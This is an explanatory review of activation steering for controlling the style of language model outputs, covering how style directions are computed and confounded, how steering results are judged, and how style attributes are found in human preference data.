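# Steering the style of language model outputs with activation directions, and judging the change

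## What style steering is, and the terms it uses

Style steering changes the tone or manner of a language model's text. A researcher adds a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state as it produces each word. This doesn't require rewriting the user's request or retraining the model. Style steering is a form of activation steering (also called activation engineering), which researchers have also tried on refusal, truthfulness and flattery.

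In one example from *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) asked Alpaca-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, how it defines happiness. With a vector for modern English, which they presume is close to the model's ordinary style, the answer began, "Happiness is a state of contentment, joy, and satisfaction in life." With a vector for Shakespearean English, it began, "Happiness is a state of contentment and joy, wherein the soul is freed", and went on to mention sorrow and mischievous fancies. The two answers give roughly the same definition in different styles. But the second also describes the soul commending itself to the Lord, although the question had nothing to do with religion.

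### Style and content

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, define style as how something is said rather than what is said, and compare it to a light filter over unchanged facts. An attribute is one nameable property of style, such as "formal" or "uses rhetorical questions". *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) illustrates formality by contrasting "Please, let us know of your needs" with "What do you want?" Attributes can also apply to a whole text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, work with 36 attributes, from all-caps emphasis and short punchy sentences to rhyme and screenplay form.

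Style is hard to separate from content. Researchers who rewrite texts in new styles have long used sentiment as a standard test case, but *Text Style Transfer* (2020) concedes that turning a positive review into a negative one arguably changes its meaning. According to the same survey, the field's working definition of style is whatever the labels on a collection of texts mark. That definition is convenient for computation, but it allows any difference between two sets of texts to count as style, including a difference in subject.

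Asking a model for an "expert" tone can change what it says as well as how it says it. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected the style words that developers commonly put in their instructions to chatbots, including "friendly", "polite", "informative" and "expert". When they told Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, to be expert, its answers gained mechanisms, alternatives, edge cases and implementation details, and came across as less efficient. They had held the answers to roughly equal length, so the new material presumably replaced other content. Keeping the content the same while changing the manner is therefore safer to treat as the goal of style steering than as a description of what happens.

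### Activations and the basic operation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Alpaca-7B, this list has 4,096 entries.

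Each layer makes two contributions. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

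Because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Steering puts one more term into that sum:

new activation = old activation + strength × style direction

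The style direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, meant to correspond to an attribute. The strength is a single number, which papers write as α, λ or *c*. For example, if an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), steering it along the direction (0.4, 1, 0) with a strength of 2 would give (2, −1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.4, 1, 0) = (2.8, 1, 0.5). A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes away from the attribute.

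A program adds the direction again for every token the model generates. In the procedure of Diallo and colleagues, the program adds a direction at every layer, and the model picks its next token from the altered activations. Subbiah and colleagues add theirs at only one layer. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula, in which the strength can differ by layer and by token. Each steered token also becomes part of the text the model continues from, so steering one token influences the ones after it.

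All of this requires reading and overwriting activations during generation, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models studied mostly have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect that a vector for formality exists is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pattern held unevenly, with one popular set of word vectors solving 75% of such analogies on an early test but under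 30% on a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that all features are directions, and the weak form holds that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, several models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of those the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, location in that model, feature and dataset.

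How well a linear classifier detects a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier reading the activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers used it to distinguish "my" stones from "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Formality might likewise turn out to be one feature in emails and a different one in essays. The mathematical arguments for linear structure also cover only a model's final layer, while experimenters tend to get the strongest steering from the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this. For style, the hypothesis is therefore a working assumption that needs to be checked for each attribute.

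### Detecting an attribute and producing it

Adding a direction to the activations may fail to make the model write formally, even if that direction perfectly separates formal from informal texts. A linear classifier shows that the activations contain this information, but the later layers may not use it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution. A vector added to activations and a vector of detector weights are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we rewrite all activations in new units so that the first entry doubles, the first entry of the added vector must also double to have the same effect. A detector multiplies each entry by a weight and sums the results, so its first weight must halve to give the same score. Converting one kind of vector into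 the other requires choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined how well two behaviours in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, could be detected and controlled. The first was wrapping JSON data in code-block markers. One direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output and, when added strongly enough, removed the wrapping from every answer. The second was the model's tendency to invent facts about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear classifier perfectly separated real names from made-up ones from the fifth layer on. But adding the difference of means (the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on the other) made the model refuse less often and invent more.

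The layout direction that worked came from the model's output vocabulary. A difference of means for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to it, and most style directions are differences of means, so this result doesn't show that layout and tone belong with the easy case.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same split with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many features. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" in the input. Amplifying it a little did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model keep repeating "school". Another feature barely tracked its input but made the word "hair" more likely in the output. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times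 as effective.

Because of such results, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for controlling models, scores detection and steering separately. Difference of means is among the best methods for detection, while ordinary prompting is the best for steering. To find out whether a style direction works, one has to generate text with it and examine the text.

### Prompts, preference pairs and judges

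Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, group the ways of controlling a model by where they intervene, and the main places are the prompt, the weights and the activations. The simplest tool is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, such as a request to be friendly. A response produced with neither a style instruction nor steering is called the neutral response and is the baseline for comparison.

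Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a record of which was preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict such preferences and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the weights without a separate reward model, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point.

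The preference doesn't have to come from a person. To make a friendly model more professional, Cho and colleagues generated one response with an instruction to be friendly but professional and another with an instruction to be friendly. They labelled the first as preferred and the second as rejected.

Researchers usually use a judge to decide whether the style changed. A judge is a language model prompted to rate a text on a stated attribute or to pick which of two texts shows it more. Cho and colleagues gave theirs a styled and a neutral response in random order and asked, for example, which was more professional. A judge can assess thousands of texts that would take human readers weeks, but its judgments are still model outputs.

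### How the method developed

Before steering was applied to language models, researchers working on image generators had found a direction that adds a smile to a face. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) took a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, kept its weights fixed, and adjusted a random vector step by step until the model reproduced a chosen sentence from that vector alone. The model reproduced sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector at the middle layers.

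They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive review sentences, did the same for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to shift sentiment. "The desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" first became repetitive text about bitterness, then "the taste is unpleasant". The drawback was that every sentence needed its own optimization.

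Turner and colleagues removed the optimization in 2023. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A single pair of words had a large effect, but it changed what the text said as much as its style.

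Konen and colleagues replaced the pair of prompts with averages over collections of labelled texts and introduced the term "style vectors". At about the same time, Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which averages over many positive and negative examples, to steer behaviours such as sycophancy.

### From examples to a judged text

In a recent experiment by Subbiah and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes instructions to show each attribute and instructions to avoid it, along with everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, discards answers that don't follow the instructions about the attribute. The researchers average the open model's activations over each group of remaining answers, and the difference between the two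 averages is the style direction. They add this direction to the same model's activations while it answers questions, and the judge scores the new text for the attribute and for coherence.

The same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, selects the examples and grades the result, and its scores also guide the choice of layer and strength. If it scores formality in an unusual way, the direction can reflect that bias and then score highly because of it. Subbiah and colleagues later tested the directions on emails and summaries, where they measured the attributes with a different judge, GPT-4o.

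## Computing a style direction by averaging activations

### The difference of means

Most style directions come from a short calculation. A researcher collects texts that show an attribute and texts that don't, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

direction = average activation with the attribute − average activation without it

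Suppose each activation had only three entries, and we had two formal texts and two informal ones. The formal texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 1). The informal texts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the direction (2, −1, 0). To steer with a strength of 0.5, the program halves this to (1, −0.5, 0) and adds it to the current activation. If that activation is (1, 0, 3), the result is (2, −0.5, 3).

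The third entry of the activations ranges from 0 to 2, but the third entry of the direction is zero because the average is the same in both groups. Any feature whose average differs between the groups stays in the direction, whether or not it has to do with style. Suppose the third entry rises with the length of a text, and our formal texts happen to be long, with activations (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 5). Their average is then (3, 1, 4) and the direction becomes (2, −1, 3), which pushes harder towards length than towards formality. Collecting more texts won't fix this if the new formal texts are also longer.

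### Trained and averaged style vectors

Konen and colleagues compared this calculation with the older approach of training vectors. To train the vectors, they ran Subramani and colleagues' optimization on Alpaca-7B for up to 400 rounds per sentence. They then averaged the vectors for all sentences in one style and subtracted the average for all other styles. For the averaged vectors, they skipped the training and used the activations the model produces when it reads the sentences. Both methods contrasted joy with all other emotions combined, so neither required knowing what style the model would otherwise have used.

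The texts were 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative, 5,000 comments selected from a Reddit collection because they fit one of six basic emotions, and 18,395 Shakespearean sentences paired with modern versions. Training vectors was so slow that it was limited to sentences of at most 50 characters and to layers 18 to 20. It still took about 100 to 150 hours per collection. After vectors that reproduced their sentence badly were dropped, each layer had 470 left for Yelp, 89 for emotions and 491 for Shakespeare. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per collection and covered every sentence.

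Averaged vectors take less compute to produce than trained ones, and they also worked better. Konen and colleagues steered answers to 49 open questions and 50 factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and scored them with standard sentiment and emotion classifiers. Averaged vectors shifted the sentiment of the open answers more than trained ones did, and trained vectors were more prone to collapse into repetition ("sadly sadly sadly"). Neither kind changed the factual answers much. Asked how to handle a rude customer, the model steered towards joy began by apologizing for the inconvenience, while the model steered towards anger wrote, "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner." Only classifiers scored these answers, but a later study by some of the same researchers used human raters for emotion. Later methods such as BiPO returned to trained directions, learning them from preference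 pairs.

In one of their examples, steering brought in an unwanted topic as well as the style. With the positive Yelp vector, the model described a typical family's day in 1980 as a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with a great variety of flavours. This is a little surprising, because the negative texts were restaurant reviews too, and a topic common to both groups should cancel out. Presumably, happy customers write about the food more than unhappy ones do, or praise in these reviews mostly uses words like "delicious".

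### How topic and length get in

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic imbalance to measure how much it harms the computed directions. They took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark, sorted the example texts into five topic groups, and built two collections of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group. They computed directions from both, using a variant of the averaging method that subtracts the average over all concepts instead of the average of one contrast group.

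The skewed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the planted topic, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular, so it was mostly a topic direction. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component, using the known topic labels, brought the score back to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic component caused the loss.

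In practice, nobody has labels for every nuisance, so Xenos and colleagues keep only the parts of a direction along which activations vary a lot for the target concept and little for the other concepts. This filter recovered most of the loss without topic labels, reaching 0.543. It also helped with ordinary data. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, their directions for basic emotions scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 61.9 for the plain difference of means.

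Length can enter in the same way. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses the recipe to obtain a length direction deliberately, contrasting verbose and terse texts written for the same prompts, and steers how long a model reasons. If the formal texts are longer than the informal ones, they would supply part of the same contrast by accident. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as other things that often differ between the two groups.

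### Where the contrasting texts come from

Labelled collections such as Yelp reviews are useful because the texts are written by people and already sorted. But the positive and negative reviews describe different meals, so they differ in content as well as sentiment.

Having a model answer each question twice, under opposite instructions, removes most of this problem, because both groups answer the same questions and the subject largely cancels. Subbiah and colleagues start from 5,000 such responses per attribute, then filter them with a judge, separating positive from negative examples at an expression score of 50 out of 100. Differences caused by the instruction don't cancel, so if the model writes more when asked to be formal, the direction will also reflect length.

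Contrastive activation addition, the method of Rimsky and colleagues, subtracts the activations within each pair and then averages the differences. With complete pairs, this gives the same vector as subtracting the two groups' averages. Pairing is useful because it balances the groups, and some of that balance is lost if a filter removes only one half of a pair.

A style direction can also be computed from prompts alone, without any answers. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pair a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to output valid JSON. They take the activation at the last token of each input, before the model has written anything, and average the difference between the two activations over many requests. They tested this on four small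 open models, using instructions about layout, letter case and language that a program can check. When the prompt didn't contain the instruction, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%, so most answers still didn't satisfy the instruction.

Even with this tightly matched contrast, the directions still contain some content. Stolfo and colleagues checked which words each direction makes more likely. The JSON direction made brackets and "JSON" more likely, as expected. But the direction for answering in Urdu also made "Islam" and "Pakistan" more likely, and the one for Hindi did the same for "India". The requests were identical in both groups, so these associations must come from the instruction.

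*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that different kinds of prompt produce directions that differ in angle and performance, though all of them helped on average. It also reports that the more closely the differences from individual pairs point the same way, the better their average steers. This alignment can be checked without generating text. If the differences point in widely different directions, the attribute may not correspond to one direction in that model, or the examples may be too mixed.

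### Which tokens to average

A text of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which to use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition, a standard method, as using only the activation at the last token of each text but adding the resulting direction at every token the model generates. Other researchers average the activations over all the tokens.

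Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied this choice and kept every later step the same. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of target: style and persona (including angry, flattering and emoji-heavy answers and the use of rhetorical questions), mentioning a given thing, refusing, and writing nonsense. A judge counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives the success rates, averaged over models and kinds of target.

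| Text given to the model | Last token only | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 25% | 43% |
| Answer alone | 22% | 20% |

Running finished texts through the model, as Konen and colleagues did, comes closest to the bottom row, even though the behaviour is most visible in those texts. Ye and colleagues explain that the activation just before an answer has to reflect what is coming next, while the activation at the end mostly reflects what has already appeared. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", where the task is complete once "small" appears. Directions read before the answer steered the model far better than directions averaged over text that already contained it.

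Style is less clear-cut, because a model that has begun an angry answer still has to keep it angry. Averaging activations over the answer therefore captures some of the useful signal along with the rest. Ye and colleagues computed directions from prompts with answers, then removed the component shared with directions read just before an answer. The success rate fell from 52% to about 31% in Gemma-2-9B, and by 8 and 19 points in the other two models.

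They also propose a better contrast. They give the model an instruction, some examples in the target style, a new question and the opening words of an answer. They then subtract the activation the model has when given only the same question and opening words. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to about 73% in Qwen2.5-7B. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so a developer who has to fix the settings in advance should expect lower rates. The rates also combine style with the other three kinds of target.

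In *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026), averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token for steering conceptual complexity. The paper built difference-of-means directions from answers of graded difficulty and steered Qwen2.5-7B to explain things at a more advanced level. A judge rated the difficulty of the explanations 8.00 out of 10 when the directions came from an average over tokens, and 5.37 when they came from the last token. The texts used to build these directions included answers, and Ye and colleagues also did better with averages for prompts with answers. The last token seems to be a good choice when the text stops where the answer would begin, but a poor one when the answer is already finished.

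### Causal-Steer: comparing two versions of the model

Averaging works best with two versions of every text that differ only in style, but such pairs take a lot of work to produce. Wang and colleagues try to avoid needing them by keeping the text the same and changing the model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

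For formality, they train one LoRA on formal texts and another on informal ones. An extra term in the training objective makes the activations of same-style texts more similar and those of different-style texts less similar. Then they run each formal text through the model with and without the formal LoRA, average each run's activations over the answer's tokens, and subtract one average from the other. Both runs process the same words, so the difference comes from the LoRA alone. They do the same with the informal texts and the informal LoRA, then flip the sign of the result.

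This produces one difference vector per text. To limit the influence of odd examples, the method first applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keeps only the top eight. It then takes the geometric median of the reduced vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because a few outliers move it less than they would move an average. At generation time, the program adds the resulting direction to the activations of the original model, without the LoRAs, at layers 18 to 23 in Qwen.

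The table compares this method with a difference of means that also averages over tokens. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The complexity scores are its ratings of how difficult the knowledge in each answer was.

| Target | Difference of means | Causal-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (higher is better) | 6.83 | 8.61 |
| Informal (lower is better) | 2.30 | 2.22 |
| Complex, Qwen2.5-7B (higher is better) | 8.00 | 8.42 |
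| Simple, Qwen2.5-7B (lower is better) | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| Complex, Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better) | 6.62 | 7.22 |
| Simple, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The large gain is in formal writing, where fluency also rose from 6.25 to 8.66. The two methods are nearly equal on these ratings when steering towards informal or simple answers. Human readers saw a bigger difference on complexity. For 50 questions, three annotators compared the outputs of Causal-Steer, the difference of means and a method that blends fine-tuned weights. They picked Causal-Steer as best 65% of the time for complex answers and 59% for simple ones, and the difference of means 23% and 26% of the time.

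Wang and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time and measured the difficulty of Qwen's complex answers again. Removing the LoRA comparison between the two model versions lowered the score from 8.42 to 7.90. Replacing the geometric median with an ordinary average lowered it by less than 0.2 points. Reading only the last token lowered it to 4.26. Reading more than the last token was therefore by far the most important choice, and any difference-of-means method can do the same.

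The formality result is also weaker evidence that the method works without parallel texts than it looks. The training data came from 16,000 parallel sentence pairs, which GPT-4.1 had turned into formal and informal answers to the same question. The method doesn't need the pairs, but they balanced the topics in the data. The best evidence comes from a variant trained only on simple explanations. Applied with the opposite sign, its direction made Qwen's answers complex almost as well as the full method did (8.40), which would be hard to explain if the method depended on matched pairs.

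Conceptual complexity is a doubtful case of style, though, because steering it can change the information in an answer. When asked whether magnetic fields affect time and space, the model compared curved spacetime to a heavy ball on a trampoline if steered towards simplicity, and brought in the Einstein–Maxwell equations if steered towards complexity. Llama's simple answers also scored lower for scientific accuracy than its complex ones (4.06 against 7.44).

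### Random vectors and changed answer formats

Adding any long enough vector disturbs a model, so a change in the output doesn't show that the direction was the right one. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran this control on Mistral-7B. Moving the strength of a difference-of-means vector for sentiment from −5 to +5 raised a classifier's positivity score by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a random vector raised it by 0.07. On school mathematics, a random vector at either extreme cut the share of correct answers from 64% to about 15%. Much of the harm to the model's arithmetic therefore comes from the length of the added vector, whatever its direction.

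Showing that a direction works better than a random vector doesn't show what the direction represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour in a situation is taboo, normal or expected. They computed the direction with taboo always listed as A, normal as B and expected as C, then reassigned the letters without changing the direction. If the direction represented "expected", it should favour whichever letter now stood for that answer.

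When the answer options were given different letters, the direction mostly kept favouring the old letter. Under the original lettering, steering moved the intended answer ahead by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under five other letterings, the push towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13. The push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and in two letterings steering made the intended answer less likely. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the effect on the letters. When the researchers took the activations before the model had seen the answer options, the effect on the letters almost vanished.

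The result isn't universal. On a dataset of actions that people had judged bad, acceptable or good, directions followed the meaning of an answer more than its letter. In a larger test that varied the letters and the order of the options, directions from Qwen2.5-7B also followed meaning more, while those from the three other models followed the letter more. A direction can also capture an answer word instead of the property of interest whenever the two coincide. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task where nearly all correct answers used one label and nearly all wrong ones another, so a direction meant to separate success from failure mainly separates the two labels. One remedy it lists is to balance the labels within each group.

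Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores can be misleading about open answers. A published refusal direction for Llama 2 greatly improved the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in free text. Style directions usually come from free text, which has no answer letters, but they can pick up the format of the examples instead. If all the formal examples are in paragraphs and all the informal ones are in bullet points, the direction may mostly control layout, and a test on questions that invite the same layouts wouldn't reveal this. Reversing the layouts, like changing the letters, would test whether the direction still controls formality.

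Directions for different styles can also overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions for empathetic and formal writing had a cosine similarity of 0.53, according to *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026). Two other ways of computing the directions from the same texts gave 0.41 and 0.49, so the overlap is not just a product of averaging. Steering this model towards empathy would probably also make its writing somewhat more formal.

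### Transfer between model families

If a sentiment direction reflects something about sentiment and not a quirk of one network, other models should have a similar one. The directions can't be compared directly, because the activations of different models have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. Kim and Han therefore use 300 fixed prompts as landmarks. They describe a direction by its cosine similarity to each landmark's activation, which gives 300 numbers in any model. To move a direction into a new model without running that model on labelled examples of the attribute, they average these descriptions over several source models and then add up the new model's landmark activations, weighted by the 300 averages.

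Kim and Han computed directions for ten properties, including sentiment and anger versus joy. In Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same property had an average similarity of 0.79. Gemma's similarity to these four was 0.19, and for sentiment it was between 0.03 and 0.15. They picked the layer in each model that made the model families look most alike, so 0.79 somewhat overstates the similarity.

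The transferred directions also steered the model, but less strongly than its own directions. In Mistral, the transferred sentiment direction shifted the classifier's score by 0.23, compared with 0.50 for the direction computed from Mistral itself. For emotion, the transferred direction shifted the score by 0.53 and Mistral's own by 1.17, while a random vector shifted it by −0.12. In both cases, the transferred direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own, which is considerable for a direction built without any emotional text from the target model.

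Even when different models produce similar directions, those directions may not isolate the intended style, because a flaw in the texts would affect every model. For toxicity, Kim and Han contrasted toxic comments with news articles, so any model that separates comments from news would produce a similar vector. Their sentiment and emotion examples are less prone to this problem because both sides of each contrast came from the same dataset.

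## Finding the style attributes in preference data

Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One replies with a one-line joke, the other with three paragraphs, a heading and a list of arguments, and the user picks the longer reply. The preference pair contains the question, both replies and the choice, but not the reason. The winning reply was longer, more serious and better organized, and it may also have been more informative. From this pair alone, we can't tell which of these the user cared about.

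To get a direction for a single style from preference data, a researcher first has to find out which attributes vary within the pairs and which of those predict the choice. The easiest direction to compute, the difference of means between all preferred and all rejected responses, would mix every attribute in which the two groups tend to differ. The candidate attributes can come from a fixed list, or an algorithm can extract them from the data.

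### Labelling pairs with a fixed list

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, assembled a list of attributes from earlier research and online discussions of how chatbots differ, such as "is more verbose" and "makes more confident statements". For each pair and attribute, Gemini-2.5-Flash picks the response that shows the attribute more, or marks a tie. The researchers then compare these picks with the human choices:

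strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs without a tie

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if two sets of picks agree as often as coin flips would and 1 if they always agree. Suppose 80% of pairs differ in how structured their formatting is, and people chose the more structured response in 60% of those. Coin flips would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the strength is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

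On 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, the highest values on the list. Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, and conciseness had the lowest value, −0.09. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on the site had much more of what its voters rewarded than the version Meta released to the public. It was more verbose in nearly every pair (0.97) and used more bold and italics (0.96).

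The strength of a preference also depends on who is choosing. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs, the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The preference for formal language rose in the same order, from about 0.10 for experts to 0.17 for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, preference data labelled by a model would exaggerate how much people care about surface style.

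These numbers are correlations, and the method scores each attribute on its own. If structured answers are usually long, both attributes get a high score even if voters care about only one of them. A fixed list also misses any attribute that nobody thought to include, although the toolkit can use a model to propose new ones.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4o directly why one response was preferred to another. They show it the prompt, both responses and which one won, and it infers the reason by picking one of five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Under style, for example, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

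This gives every pair a readable explanation, but the explanation is GPT-4o's guess after being told which response was preferred. GPT-4o must also give a style reason even if style did not affect the preference. Feedback Forensics avoids both problems by labelling only which response shows an attribute more, then using statistics to relate the attribute to preference.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find attributes without a list, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. An encoder turns the activation into a longer list of feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

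feature values = ReLU(encoder weights × activation + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights × feature values + decoder bias

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the network adjusts both sets of weights to make this quantity small:

loss = squared reconstruction error + penalty × sum of the feature values

The penalty discourages using many features at once, so most values end up at zero and the remaining ones have to capture patterns that come up often. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so people or language models name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that give it a high value.

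Each feature also has its own column in the decoder weights, which is a vector in activation space. Adding a multiple of this vector to an activation steers the model, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations provides thousands of candidate steering directions.

### "What's In My Human Feedback?"

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to describe preference pairs instead of activations. Its method, WIMHF, uses a separate OpenAI model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a whole text. It then subtracts one response's embedding from the other's and trains the autoencoder on the differences.

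The autoencoder has only 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. It keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. It also allows negative values, so an emoji feature is positive if response A has more emoji, negative if response B does, and zero if they don't differ.

GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing how the responses differ. To check the description, the researchers have a smaller version of GPT-5 use it to label 300 other pairs, and they drop the feature if the labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this check. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, only 4.9 passed.

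The last step estimates how each feature relates to the human choice, using a logistic regression that also takes length into account:

log-odds that A wins = constant + β × feature value + γ × difference in length

A positive β means that responses with more of the feature tend to win against responses of the same length.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Together, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model trained on the same choices reached 0.766, so a handful of named features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. That share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of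 judgments about helpful and harmless answers.

Some annotators had written down why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. A judge found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is decent evidence that the features reflect what people noticed, though the 33% match rate shows that the test was lenient.

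### The same style can win in one dataset and lose in another

The table shows how a style of answering changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, annotators started conversations about their values and compared answers from one model. PRISM has a similar design but uses answers from 21 models. The Reddit data consist of comments and their upvotes.

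| Dataset | Attribute of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |

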